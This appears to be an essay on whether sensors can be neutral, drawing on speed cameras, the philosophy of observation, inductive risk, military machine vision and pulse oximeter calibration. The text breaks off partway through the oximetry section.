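# Can Sensors Be Neutral? How Machines Frame What People See and Decide

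## What a sensor does and what "neutral" could mean

A sensor is a device that turns a physical quantity, such as light, heat or radio echoes, into a signal. Examples include thermometers, cameras, radars and the fingertip clips that estimate a patient's blood oxygen. Doctors, police officers and soldiers rarely work with the signal itself. They usually work with "the picture", which is whatever the equipment shows them, such as an image, a number, a label, a map symbol or a list of names. People commonly treat the picture as plain fact and assume that judgement enters only when someone decides what to do.

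Many philosophers and social scientists who study science have long rejected that division. In *Sensing in/security*, Klimburg-Witjes, Poechhacker and Bowker argue that sensors register only what their designers thought relevant, and that sensing is therefore "always also a political act". This is a sweeping claim, and a speed camera is a simple case to start testing it on.

### From the road to the fine

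There are seven steps between a passing car and a fine: the placement of the sensor, the signal, the calibration, the threshold, the category, the stored record and a person's decision. Researchers have documented most of these steps in Chicago, which runs one of the largest camera programmes in the United States.

People decide where to put a sensor before it measures anything. Illinois lets Chicago put speed cameras only in Child Safety Zones, the areas within an eighth of a mile of schools and parks, and in no more than a fifth of those zones. *Red-Light and Speed Cameras* (Sutton and Tilahun, 2022), a study for the city, counted 161 speed cameras in 68 of nearly 1,500 zones. Drivers whose routes avoid the cameras get no tickets from them, however badly they drive.

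A typical radar camera measures a change in frequency. The radar sends out a radio wave, and the echo from an approaching car comes back at a slightly higher frequency. The shift is 2*fv* cos *θ* / *c*, where *f* is the transmitted frequency, *v* the car's speed, *θ* the angle between the beam and the car's path, and *c* the speed of light. At 24 gigahertz, a car heading straight for the radar at 30 mph shifts the echo by about 2,150 hertz. Equipment can also break. Cunningham (2026) reported in *C&AG* that faults in two fixed cameras in Ireland invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences.

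The frequency a radar measures still has to be converted into a speed. Calibration means fitting the rule that turns the raw signal into a reading, using cases whose true value is known. In *Materiality and Risk in the Age of Pervasive AI Sensors*, Stewart, Moss and colleagues (2024) give the example of checking a digital thermometer in boiling water. A radar's reading also depends on the beam's angle to the traffic. If that angle is 20 degrees and the installer doesn't correct for it, a car doing 40 mph reads as slightly under 38. Chicago leaves calibration to a private vendor. Stewart and colleagues also warn that a sensor properly calibrated for some settings may be used in others.

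The threshold is the score above which a system reports a match, an alarm or a target. Chicago's rules set a $35 fine for driving 6 to 10 mph over the limit, but the city sent those tickets only at 10 mph over until 2021, when it lowered the threshold to 6. ProPublica's *Chicago's Race-Neutral Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most* describes a driver who received eight speeding tickets that year, five of them for going 6 or 7 mph over. Under the earlier threshold, the same radar readings would not have led to those five tickets.

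A measured speed becomes an offence only when it is labelled "speeding", which presupposes a valid limit. On the A20 at Sidcup, in south-east London, temporary limits applied from October 2023 to October 2024. London Assembly's *A20 temporary speed limits need investigating* repeats a call for an independent inquiry into them. *'This could not be simpler'* (Weston, 2026) reported that the city's mayor, Sadiq Khan, was under pressure to show that the resulting fines were lawful. Even perfect speed readings would not settle that dispute, because the fines also depend on whether the limits were valid.

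The system also relies on stored records, such as who owns a number plate and which speed limit currently applies. Chicago mails the notice to the registered owner, because nobody knows who was driving. On some English roads the limit changes with the traffic, so the camera needs to have the limit currently shown on the sign. National Highways, the state-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A roads, admitted in *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) that the camera sometimes did not have it. Autocar's *Thousands wrongly fined for speeding due to speed camera fault* explains that when the sign changed to a higher limit, the camera's threshold followed after a slight delay, so the system could record drivers who were obeying the sign as speeding. According to the official account, the fault was in the timing between camera and sign, not in the measured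 speeds.

The last step is human review, which Illinois law requires for every event that triggers a camera. The vendor's staff look at the images and video, and the city's Department of Finance makes the final determination. According to Sutton and Tilahun, only 28% of speed-camera events in 2019 ended as enforceable violations. The reviewers clearly did not approve events automatically, but the rest were not necessarily false alarms, since an unreadable plate would be reason enough to drop a case.

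### Four meanings of "neutral"

American campaigners and officials have promoted traffic cameras as a "race-neutral" alternative to police stops. Whether they are right depends on which of four meanings of "neutral" is used.

"Neutral" can mean causally independent, so that the signal depends on the world and not on what the observer believes or wants. A speed radar has a strong claim to neutrality in this sense, because an operator's suspicion of a driver cannot change the frequency of an echo, though suspicion can change whom an officer pulls over. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) compared speed-camera tickets and police stops in Chicago with the racial make-up of drivers on the same roads, estimated from mobile phone location data. On roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers made up 70% of police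 stops on average (University of Illinois Chicago, *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*) and 54% of speed-camera tickets (University of Sydney, *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police*, 2024).

One weakness of the comparison is that camera tickets do not list a driver's race, so the researchers inferred it from the census tract to which the city mailed the ticket. Tilahun, a coauthor, also said that the reason for the cameras' small excess is unclear and might be something the team did not examine, such as drivers' ages. Even so, the gap between 54% and 70% is large, and people who doubt that sensors can be neutral should acknowledge it as a point in the cameras' favor.

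"Neutral" can also mean that errors are no larger or more frequent for one group than for another. Causal independence does not guarantee this, because an instrument can be unaffected by its operator's wishes and still work less well on some bodies or materials than on others. There is no obvious way for speed radar to be less accurate for one racial group, since the echo comes from the car. The Chicago percentages do not test this because they are based on tickets, and counting errors would require knowing who was really speeding. If the streets where one group lives encourage speeding, even a camera that makes no errors will ticket groups at different rates.

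Chicago's streets do seem to differ in that way. This matters for completeness, the condition that no information relevant to the decision is missing because of where, when or how the sensor recorded. ProPublica compared two cameras on roads with the same 30 mph limit. The West 127th Street camera overlooks four lanes of traffic beside a steel plant, on a stretch that qualifies for a camera because a little-used bike trail crosses nearby. The West Montrose Avenue camera stands by a park on a two-lane road with a pedestrian island and bright crosswalks. In 2020 the West 127th Street camera led to 22,389 tickets for driving at least 11 mph over the limit, and the West Montrose Avenue camera led to five.

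A ticket from West 127th Street records the driver's speed but not the road design that encouraged it. ProPublica found that the ten cameras that issued the most speeding tickets were all on four-lane roads, while eight of the ten that issued the fewest were on two-lane streets. The city had spread its cameras roughly evenly among Black, Latino and white neighbourhoods. Yet from 2015 to 2019, households in majority-Black ZIP codes received camera tickets, for speeding and red lights combined, at more than twice the rate of households in majority-white ones.

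This is consistent with the finding of Xu and colleagues because the two comparisons have different denominators. Xu and colleagues looked at who gets a ticket among people driving on a road with a camera, which takes the camera's position as given. ProPublica compared households across the whole city, so its figure also reflects where the cameras stand, how those roads are built and how much people have to drive. A camera can treat passing cars alike even when its placement strongly affects who is caught.

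The location of police patrols can strongly affect who gets stopped. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* found that in ten American cities, areas with 10% of the residents accounted for 56% to 76% of speeding stops. When enforcement is this concentrated, a small change in where police look can produce a large demographic disparity, though the affected group varied by city.

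The remaining sense of "neutral" is value-free, meaning that the categories and thresholds contain no judgement about what matters. A speed camera cannot be neutral in this sense. When Chicago lowered its ticketing threshold, the mayor's office pointed to a surge in traffic deaths, while many observers called the change a money grab. Either way, someone had to weigh injuries against fines. Part of any margin above the speed limit also allows for measurement error. The size of that part depends on how much worse it is to fine an innocent driver than to miss a guilty one, a problem philosophers call inductive risk.

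None of this makes the threshold illegitimate. Sutton and Tilahun estimated, as ProPublica reports, that the speed cameras reduced expected fatal and severe-injury crashes by 15%, and a camera with no threshold would be useless. The argument of Klimburg-Witjes and colleagues about designers' choices counts against completeness and value-freedom, but it doesn't count against the causal independence of the radar echo unless observation itself depends on what the observer already believes, a thesis known as theory-ladenness.

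### False positives and base rates

A false positive is a case that a system wrongly reports as a match or a threat. The English camera fault produced about 2,650 of them from 2021 to 2025. In *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, the transport minister, Lightwood, compared that number with some 6 million activations of the affected cameras, which means about 0.04% of the activations were false positives.

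That reassuring figure depends on the base rate as well as the quality of the cameras. The base rate is the share of a population that has the property in question, here the share of drivers who are speeding. Suppose a camera catches every speeder and wrongly flags one law-abiding driver in a thousand. If 10,000 cars pass it on a road where one driver in ten speeds, it flags 1,000 speeders and 9 law-abiding drivers, so fewer than 1% of its reports are wrong. If 10,000 cars pass the same camera on a road where one driver in a thousand speeds, it flags 10 speeders and about 10 law-abiding drivers, so about half its reports are wrong.

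The proportion of reports that are correct is *sb* / (*sb* + *e*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of true cases the system catches and *e* is the share of innocent cases it flags. When *b* is very small, the second term in the denominator can be much larger than the first even if *e* is tiny, in which case most reports are wrong. This is less of a problem for detecting speeding, which is common on many roads, than for detecting most of the things police and armies search for, which are rare.

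A count of false positives also includes only the ones somebody has found. The English fault reached ministers after a driver on the M5 motorway challenged a speeding offence. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026), a critical commentary, quotes the independent review by Westall, which dates National Highways' first warning to January 2025 and lists "Voices not heard" among the failings. The company did not have the supplier stop sending data from the variable-speed cameras to the police until October 2025. Further testing then found a possible second problem from the same 2019 upgrade. *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Home Office revoked the approval that the camera model needs for enforcement.

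### When software advises and a person decides

A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. In Chicago's ticketing process, for example, the equipment flags a possible violation, and an official accepts or rejects it. Hospital monitors that raise alarms and programs that rank possible targets for an officer to approve do the same kind of job. How much the person's review adds depends on what they can check and whether they check it. They may instead fall into automation bias, the habit of giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants.

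Checking gets harder when a system combines several sensors, a practice engineers call sensor fusion. Stewart and colleagues note that combined data support inferences that no single stream would, and Klimburg-Witjes and colleagues observe that when cloud blocks a satellite's view, another sensor in the network is likely to take over. But the display may not show the handover. Suppose a map displays one symbol for one truck. A camera identified the truck an hour ago, before the cloud came in, and since then a radar that cannot tell one truck from another has supplied the position. Because the symbol has not changed, an officer looking at it has no particular reason to ask whether this is still the same truck, as they would if they knew that only the radar was tracking it.

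The English cameras are a small real example. One system measured speed, another set the sign, and the delay between them caused the error. A record of 58 mph under a limit of 50 does not show that the sign had just changed to 60.

This raises the questions of whether a sensor can be neutral in any of the four senses once it is part of such a chain, and who is responsible for the decision when the picture is wrong or leaves out something important. Even a Chicago speeding ticket involves state legislators who restrict the sites, a city government that picks the threshold, a vendor that calibrates the equipment and screens the footage, and a finance official who approves the notice.

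When a speed camera makes a mistake, it is fairly easy to tell which step went wrong. In a hospital or a war, several steps can fail together, so this report uses cases that each isolate one step as far as real events allow. Pulse oximeters isolate calibration, and police face searches isolate the threshold. The military cases distinguish between the category, the stored record and the judgement of the person at the screen.

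## The argument that observation is never neutral, and the replies

The speed radar is causally independent only if people can separate a reading from what they already believe. Over the past century, many philosophers, historians and critics have argued that they can't. Some reject causal independence itself. Others accept it but dispute completeness or value-freedom, so a reply that refutes one argument may not apply to another.

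### The ideal of the machine that records

The belief that a machine should record the world without human judgement is fairly recent. In *Objectivity* (2007), the historians Daston and Galison trace it through scientific atlases, the books of reference images from which anatomists, botanists and astronomers learned what to look for. Eighteenth-century atlas makers corrected the specimen in front of them to show the ideal leaf or skeleton. By the later nineteenth century, many scientists saw such corrections as a vice. They wanted procedures, photography above all, that would record nature with as little human interference as possible, an ideal Daston and Galison call mechanical objectivity.

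The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) retells Daston and Galison's story of the physicist Arthur Worthington, who in 1875 was studying how drops of liquid splash on a hard surface. He used flashes of light to fix each splash in his eye, then drew it from memory. The drawings showed neat, symmetrical rays. When he turned to photography in 1894, the splashes came out ragged. Looking back through his drawings, he found that he had recorded some lopsided splashes and dismissed them as accidents.

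Worthington's mistake is evidence that belief shapes observation, and the way he discovered it suggests that a machine can help reveal such mistakes. Daston and Galison also describe the limits of mechanical objectivity. In the twentieth century, atlas makers in fields such as radiology found unedited images hard to use and turned to what they call trained judgement. A machine still makes the record, but an expert spends years learning which of its features to ignore.

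### What the observer already believes

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that even a perfect recording of an experiment needs substantial interpretation. He imagines a visitor to a laboratory who sees an iron bar swinging and a mirror throwing a band of light onto a scale. When the visitor asks what is going on, the physicist replies that he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. Both of them can see the band of light, but inferring a resistance from it takes a good deal of electrical theory, and an error in that theory would make the measurement wrong however carefully anyone read the scale.

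Duhem wrote about how people interpret instruments. Hanson (1958), in *Patterns of Discovery*, extended the point to seeing itself. He imagines the astronomers Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe watching the dawn together. Kepler believes the sun stays still and the earth moves, and Tycho believes the reverse. Hanson argues that in an important sense they do not see the same thing, because what people know shapes what they observe. He called seeing a "theory-laden" undertaking, which gave the thesis its name.

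Thomas Kuhn added evidence from psychology in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The psychologists Bruner and Postman had briefly shown people trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts. People reported seeing an ordinary card, and described the trick card correctly only after repeated showings. Kuhn inferred that scientists with rival theories may have different visual experiences when they look at the same thing.

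According to the argument from theory-ladenness, what people observe, or at least how they describe it, depends on concepts they already have, which come from theories. Instruments do not remove this dependence, because people need theory to build them and to interpret what they show. Therefore, on this view, no observation can neutrally settle a disagreement between people who hold different theories.

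The premises are largely right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. In *The Terminal Obsession*, Norton (2025) objects that Hanson conflates two senses of "see". Two people can get the same view of a house although only one of them recognises it as a childhood home, and there is nothing mysterious about that. His main reply is a procedure he calls winding back. When people dispute what an observation means, they can retrace the process that produced it until they reach a stage they can describe without using either disputed theory.

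In the eighteenth century, the chemist Joseph Priestley thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier came to think it used up oxygen. Priestley taught Lavoisier a test in which the chemist mixes an unknown gas with nitric oxide over water and measures how far the water level moves. Priestley took the change as a measure of phlogiston and Lavoisier eventually took it as a measure of oxygen, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they reported the same water levels.

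People can also catch a bias that the observers don't notice. In the 1920s, assistants in Hans Pettersson's laboratory watched a screen for faint flashes, which they took as evidence that certain elements were breaking up under bombardment. Researchers in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory saw no such flashes from the same elements. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, alternated between normal runs and runs in which no particle could hit the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both, which discredited the data.

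Norton acknowledges that winding back is possible only if somebody has kept the records. Physicists usually have them, but an officer looking at a symbol on a map usually doesn't, or has no time to check them. So the reply is a good defence of science but a weaker defence of the displays people use to make quick decisions.

Ian Hacking's defence of microscopes, in the chapter *Microscopes* of his book *Representing and Intervening* (1983), is bolder because it concerns things that nobody can check with the naked eye. He grants that people need theory to make a microscope but denies that they need it to use one. Hardly any biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist. Biologists learn to use a microscope by interfering with the specimen. For example, they push a tiny glass needle through a cell wall and watch fluid come out of the tip as they turn a screw. With practice they learn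 to tell real structures from the marks that the instrument or the preparation leaves.

Hacking's best-known argument concerns dense bodies, which are small spots in blood platelets. Biologists find the same spots with an electron microscope and with a fluorescence microscope, which work on very different physical principles. If the spots were artefacts, two unrelated processes would have had to produce the same false pattern, which Hacking thinks would be a "preposterous coincidence".

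The philosopher Bas van Fraassen was not persuaded. He pointed out that astronauts could go to Jupiter and look at its moons directly, whereas nobody can shrink to the size of a paramecium to check what a microscope shows. In his view, accepting a scientific theory means believing only what it says about things people could observe unaided. His objection matters little for most sensors in medicine, policing and war, which people use largely to find out about people, vehicles and buildings. Independence between instruments matters much more, because two cameras behind the same haze can agree and both be wrong, as can two programs trained on the same labelled images. Agreement between them would therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement between Hacking's microscopes.

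### Sorting things into categories

Even when an observation is sound, someone has to decide what to record it as. Geoffrey Bowker, later a coauthor of *Sensing in/security*, and Susan Leigh Star examine this decision in *Sorting Things Out* (1999). One of their cases is apartheid South Africa, where officials had to assign every person to a racial group, which determined where that person could live. Officials put members of some families in different groups, and the group they recorded for each person was not a fact that existed before the classification scheme.

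Bowker and Star's general argument is that things do not come already sorted, so people must decide which differences matter before they can sort them. Difference thus becomes "the prime negotiated entity", a phrase from their book quoted in Suchman's *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025). Forms, budgets and databases then depend on the categories, and people forget that anyone negotiated them. The conclusion is that a record reflects the judgements of whoever drew up its categories, even if the clerk who fills it in is fair. *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013), a collection edited by Lisa Gitelman, makes a similar case about numbers, which look raw only when people forget the work that went into producing them.

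Whether home or hospital birth looks safer can depend on which outcomes researchers categorize as harms, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Kristen Intemann. American studies that find home birth less safe for low-risk parents typically count deaths of infants and parents, which are rare in both settings. They leave out caesarean sections and episiotomies (surgical cuts to widen the vaginal opening), which are relatively common in hospitals. Counting deaths more carefully would not settle whether a caesarean is a harm.

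Military software has the same difficulty. The US Defense Department announced Project Maven in 2017 to automate the analysis of drone video. Suchman recounts that people labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories, to create its first training data, and that one object mentioned in press reports was an "ISIS pickup truck". A camera can record a truck's shape and colour, but whether the truck belongs to an armed group depends on who is using it and why, which may not be visible. Labels for people, such as "military-aged male", can also suggest more than the video shows.

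James Bogen and James Woodward answered worries about raw data well before Gitelman's book appeared. *Saving the Phenomena* (1988) distinguishes data, the individual readings, from phenomena, the stable features of the world that scientists infer from them. For example, lead melts at about 327.5°C, though a given thermometer reading may be slightly off. When the physiologist Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerves, his data also reflected quirks of his galvanometers, the positions of the electrodes and the heavy tread of his teacher, A. V. Hill, on the stairs outside. Katz still learned about nerves. He could tell when his equipment was responding to Hill's footsteps, and scientists have statistical methods for handling many less obvious disturbances.

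This is a strong reply to the view that messy, processed data cannot support solid conclusions. It works best where researchers can repeat a measurement many times and the errors have different causes, but a doctor or a drone crew may have to act on a few readings of one patient or one truck. The reply was also not meant to justify a bad category. A program could identify a certain kind of truck with perfect consistency, and its users could still be wrong to call it an "ISIS pickup truck".

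### Where the view comes from

In *Situated Knowledges*, an essay in feminist philosophy of science, Haraway (1988) shifts attention from the observer's concepts to the observer's position. She rejects "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere" on two premises. The first is that every eye, living or mechanical, works from a particular position and picks up some things and not others. This applies to an insect's compound eye, a spy satellite and the space probe whose signals become colour photographs in coffee-table books. The second is that people who take up a position are responsible for what it enables them to do. A picture that seems to come from nowhere hides both the position and the people who should answer for it. Haraway concludes that "only partial perspective promises objective vision".

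Haraway rejects relativism, the view that every perspective is as good as any other. She calls it another god trick because it too avoids taking responsibility for a position. She wants "faithful accounts of a 'real' world". She also warns against romanticising the viewpoint of people with little power, although she thinks they are more likely to notice the trick. Her argument is therefore compatible with a sensor being accurate, but it opposes presenting even an accurate sensor's view as complete.

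The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a study of stumptail macaques in which the researcher wired up females to record the muscle contractions and heart rates of orgasm, but used the male's heart rate as the signal to start recording. When Lloyd pointed out that the vast majority of female orgasms in this species occur during sex among females, the researcher replied that he was interested only in the important ones. His equipment could have worked flawlessly and still missed most of the orgasms it was supposed to record.

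In the *Eye/Machine* films (2000–2003) and the essay *Phantom Images* (2004), the German filmmaker Harun Farocki examined what he called operational images, which form part of an operation and do not exist mainly to depict something for a viewer. Footage from a camera in a missile's nose is an example, because the missile can steer by it whether or not anyone is watching. This adds a premise to the argument about position, that the purpose of a picture governs what goes into it. Engineers who design a guidance camera need it to pick up the features that keep the missile on course, but they have no comparable need for it to show whether a family lives in the building.

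Suchman, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, applies these concerns to the military idea of situational awareness. Endsley, who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, defined situational awareness in 1995 as perceiving the elements of an environment, understanding what they mean and projecting what they will do next. On that model, a complete situation already exists, the "fog of war" hides it, and better sensors clear the fog. Suchman objects that the equipment and the doctrine help create the distinctions they are supposed to detect. In a presentation she quotes, a defence contractor proposed that, where friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible", with motion as the first sign. This suits software that detects changes between video frames, but people move in unusual ways for many innocent reasons.

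Suchman's most useful point is that "accuracy" has two meanings in this debate. It can mean that a missile hits what the crew aimed at, or that the crew aimed at a legitimate target, and better guidance improves only the first. She cites a count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism of 3,341 people killed in American drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. The Bureau listed 52 of them as high-profile targets, 190 as children, 534 as other civilians and 2,565 as "other". These figures do not show that most of the dead were wrongly targeted, since "other" may well include fighters. But anyone who calls the strikes precise needs to know who those 2,565 people were, as well as whether the missiles hit what the crews aimed at.

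The philosopher Kendall Walton gives the best defence of the camera's neutrality in *Transparent Pictures* (1984). He imagines an explorer in the jungle who hallucinates a dinosaur. If the explorer sketches what he thinks he sees, the sketch will show a dinosaur, but if he takes a photograph, it will show only the jungle. The sketch depends on what he believes, while the photograph depends on the scene and would change if the scene did, even if he noticed nothing. Walton concludes that people literally see things through photographs, much as they do through mirrors and telescopes. He admits that photographers choose what to shoot and can mislead. He and Haraway can both be right, because he claims that what a photograph shows is causally independent of the photographer's beliefs, while she disputes that it can show everything.

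Walton also recognized that dependence on the scene is not enough for seeing. He imagined a machine that responds to the light from a scene by printing a description of it in words. Nobody's beliefs intervene between the scene and the printout, but a person who reads the printout does not see the scene. The machine was a thought experiment in 1984, but software that draws a box round a vehicle in a video and labels it now does much the same thing.

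Ye (2024), in *And Then the Hammer Broke*, argues that machine vision changes Haraway's problem. A telescope or microscope supplied the visual features and a person worked out what they meant, but current machine vision does both and gives people a conclusion. People using the older instruments played god by forgetting that they were looking through an instrument, whereas people using machine vision are tempted to treat the machine as the god and accept its conclusions as universal. Ye is fairly hopeful, because a machine consists of hardware, code and examples that people collected, which makes it a poor candidate for a god. When it fails, people notice that it is a particular tool with particular limits, as a carpenter notices a hammer when it breaks.

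That hope depends on someone being able to notice. Saugmann (2019), in *Military techno-vision*, points out that militaries keep most of their imaging systems secret and release little of their footage, much of it promotional. The public therefore gets the impression that these systems produce plain facts, and seldom sees the ambiguous material behind them.

Training software on labelled examples also weakens Walton's defence. The operator's beliefs may not affect the label on the screen, but the beliefs of the people who labelled the training images do, because the software learned from them how to connect what the camera records with a word. If they tended to treat a certain style of dress as a sign of hostility, the software will tend to do so as well. Causal independence therefore has to be checked for both the camera and the labels.

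### Whose death counts as a loss

People who agree about what a picture shows can still differ over how much it matters. In *Frames of War* (2010 edition), Judith Butler examines why some deaths in war lead to public grief and others hardly register. Butler argues that people mourn only those they already recognise as having lives that can be lost. That recognition depends partly on frames, the ways images, captions, reports and official categories present people. Some frames present them as targets, instruments or numbers. The picture has therefore already helped to settle what Butler calls "whose life is a life" before anyone argues about whether a killing was justified.

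Work by the journalist Azmat Khan, which Suchman discusses, offers some evidence for this. Khan and her team analysed more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian deaths from air strikes between September 2014 and January 2018, and she spent five years investigating on the ground. She found that the military had failed to detect civilians and to investigate at the scene, and that death rates "vastly exceeded" its own numbers, which meant that people in the military could hardly grieve for or learn from the deaths it had not recorded.

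The same evidence counts against the stronger claim people sometimes draw from Butler, that there are no facts outside the frame. Khan's criticism works because the number of people who died did not depend on the assessments, and she could investigate those deaths. Butler, too, stresses that frames can fail. The guards who photographed prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq did not intend to expose a crime, but the photographs did so once they reached a wider public. Butler's argument is best taken as a challenge to value-freedom. Someone decides which deaths an institution looks for and how it records them, and those decisions reflect judgements about whose lives matter.

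### Constructed does not mean unreliable

Each of these critics shows that people construct the picture, in the sense that it would have been different if designers, labellers or operators had chosen differently. This doesn't imply that the picture is unreliable or arbitrary. Suppose the picture is *R* = *f*(*x*, *d*), where *x* is the state of the world and *d* stands for all the human choices. *R* is constructed if it changes when *d* changes. It can still be reliable, meaning that, with *d* held fixed, it changes with *x* in a way that lets people work out what *x* is.

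The operator of a thermal camera, for example, can choose whether warm things appear white or black. The choice is a convention that alters every pixel, but a warm boat on a cold sea stands out either way. A record made for a strange purpose can still be useful. Babylonian observers recorded eclipses to make astrological predictions, and geophysicists now use the same tablets to study why the day is getting longer.

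The choices in *d* are also not arbitrary when people can test them. David Kinnebrook, an assistant at the Royal Observatory at Greenwich, recorded stars crossing the telescope's lines 0.5 to 0.8 seconds later than his superior, Nevil Maskelyne. Astronomers later found that careful observers differ persistently in this way. Norton describes how they eventually calibrated each observer by measuring the person's error with an artificial star whose true crossing time they knew. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has proposed a comparable test for values in research. Values are legitimate, on her account, as long as they do not drive the inquiry to a predetermined conclusion, so that the evidence can still contradict what the researchers hoped or assumed.

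Still, a constructed picture is not reliable by default. As late as the 1860s there were serious debates about whether globules seen under the microscope were part of living material, and Hacking notes that they were artefacts. To find out whether a picture is reliable, people need to compare it with cases where they know the truth, under conditions like those in which they mean to use it.

### How sure is sure enough?

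Even a reliable sensor sometimes leaves its user unsure, and someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that science cannot avoid this decision. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must judge when it is strong enough to accept or reject one, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. This problem is called inductive risk. Rudner's example was that people should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

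Decision theory makes the dependence exact. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a miss, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Someone who acts on the claim is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × c_FP. Someone who holds back is wrong with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *p* × c_FN. Acting is better when

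(1 − *p*) × c_FP < *p* × c_FN,

and rearranging gives the rule: act if

*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a false positive is nine times as bad as a miss, it is better to act only when *p*, the probability that the claim is true, is above a threshold of 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. At *p* = 0.8, acting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, against 0.8 for holding back, so it is better to hold back even though the claim is probably true. At *p* = 0.95, the expected loss is 0.45 for acting and 0.95 for holding back, so it is better to act. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive, as it might be for a hospital alarm, the threshold falls to 0.1. The rule covers only two options, and looking again may be better than either. Information about the signal can't determine how bad one error is relative to the other, so police forces have to make that judgment when they decide what score counts as a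 face-recognition match.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. They should report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act, because one hypothesis can bear on many decisions, and an error can be more serious in some than in others. The claim that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus needs more support if the vaccine is for children than if it is for animals, so the scientist has no single standard of evidence to apply. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in something is different from accepting a claim about that confidence. He seems right about this, and he would win the argument if Rudner's objection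 were the only one.

Heather Douglas found a better objection in the judgements scientists make before anyone calculates a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her study of laboratory research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Scientists exposed animals to dioxins and examined slides of rat liver for tumours, some of which were borderline. Calling the doubtful slides malignant will tend to make dioxins look more dangerous, which may lead to overregulation of the chemical industry, while calling them benign risks leaving the public with too little protection. These judgements become part of the data, so they affect any probability later calculated from it.

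A defender of Jeffrey can answer that the scientist should report the doubtful slides as doubtful. Gregor Betz makes roughly this argument in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013), where he says scientists can hedge their claims until hardly anyone would dispute them. That may work for a long report on climate policy, but an alarm that gives the chance of an emergency as somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9 is less helpful to a nurse.

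A sensor that reports only a probability therefore avoids part of the problem. A doctor or officer who sees 0.7 can weigh the consequences for the case at hand, whereas the label "hostile" depends on a threshold that users may never have seen. But engineers still have to decide how strong an echo must be before the system treats it as an object, and what category the probability refers to.

They also have to choose which cases to calibrate the sensor on. Suppose the claim is true in half of those cases, and the sensor learns to report 0.95 for a certain signal. Because the starting odds were even, the signal is 19 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. If an army or a hospital then uses the sensor where the claim is true in only one case in a hundred, the starting odds are 1 to 99. The signal raises them to 19 to 99, a probability of about 0.16, but the screen still shows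 0.95. A person who has carefully set a threshold of 0.9 will act on this signal and be wrong about five times in six.

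## Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a fingertip, that estimates how much oxygen a patient's blood is carrying. Nurses and doctors rely on it to decide who needs oxygen and who can safely go home. Its signal, like a speed radar's echo, doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Yet many oximeters give higher readings for people with dark skin than for people with light skin whose blood holds the same amount of oxygen. The error arises when the device converts light into a reading, because the rule it uses works better for some people's skin than for others'.

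### From red light to a percentage

Haemoglobin is the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen, and oxygen saturation is the percentage of it that has oxygen attached. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more red light and somewhat less infrared light than haemoglobin with oxygen. An oximeter therefore shines red light (a wavelength of about 660 nanometres) and infrared light (often about 940) into the finger and measures how much of each comes out.

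Skin, bone and the blood in the veins absorb light too. To pick out the arteries, the device uses the heartbeat. Each beat pushes blood into the finger's arteries, so a little less light gets through for a moment. The signal for each colour thus has a small pulsing part, which engineers label AC, and a large steady part, DC. The device divides one by the other for each colour and then takes the ratio of the two results:

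R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_IR / DC_IR).

A red pulse of 13 units and an infrared pulse of 20, each on top of a steady signal of 2,000, give an R of 0.65. When the blood loses oxygen, the red pulse grows relative to the infrared one, so R rises.

R still has to become a percentage, and tissue scatters red and infrared light too differently for simple theory to give the answer. Manufacturers calibrate on people instead. As *Noninvasive hemoglobin sensing and imaging* explains, volunteers originally breathed air with less and less oxygen until their saturation had fallen from 100% to as low as 70%, and researchers fitted a line relating R to the true values. Each manufacturer keeps its own curve secret, but a common textbook approximation, which *Heart-rate tuned comb filters for processing photoplethysmogram (PPG) signals in pulse oximetry* took from a chip maker, is

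reading = 110 − 25R.

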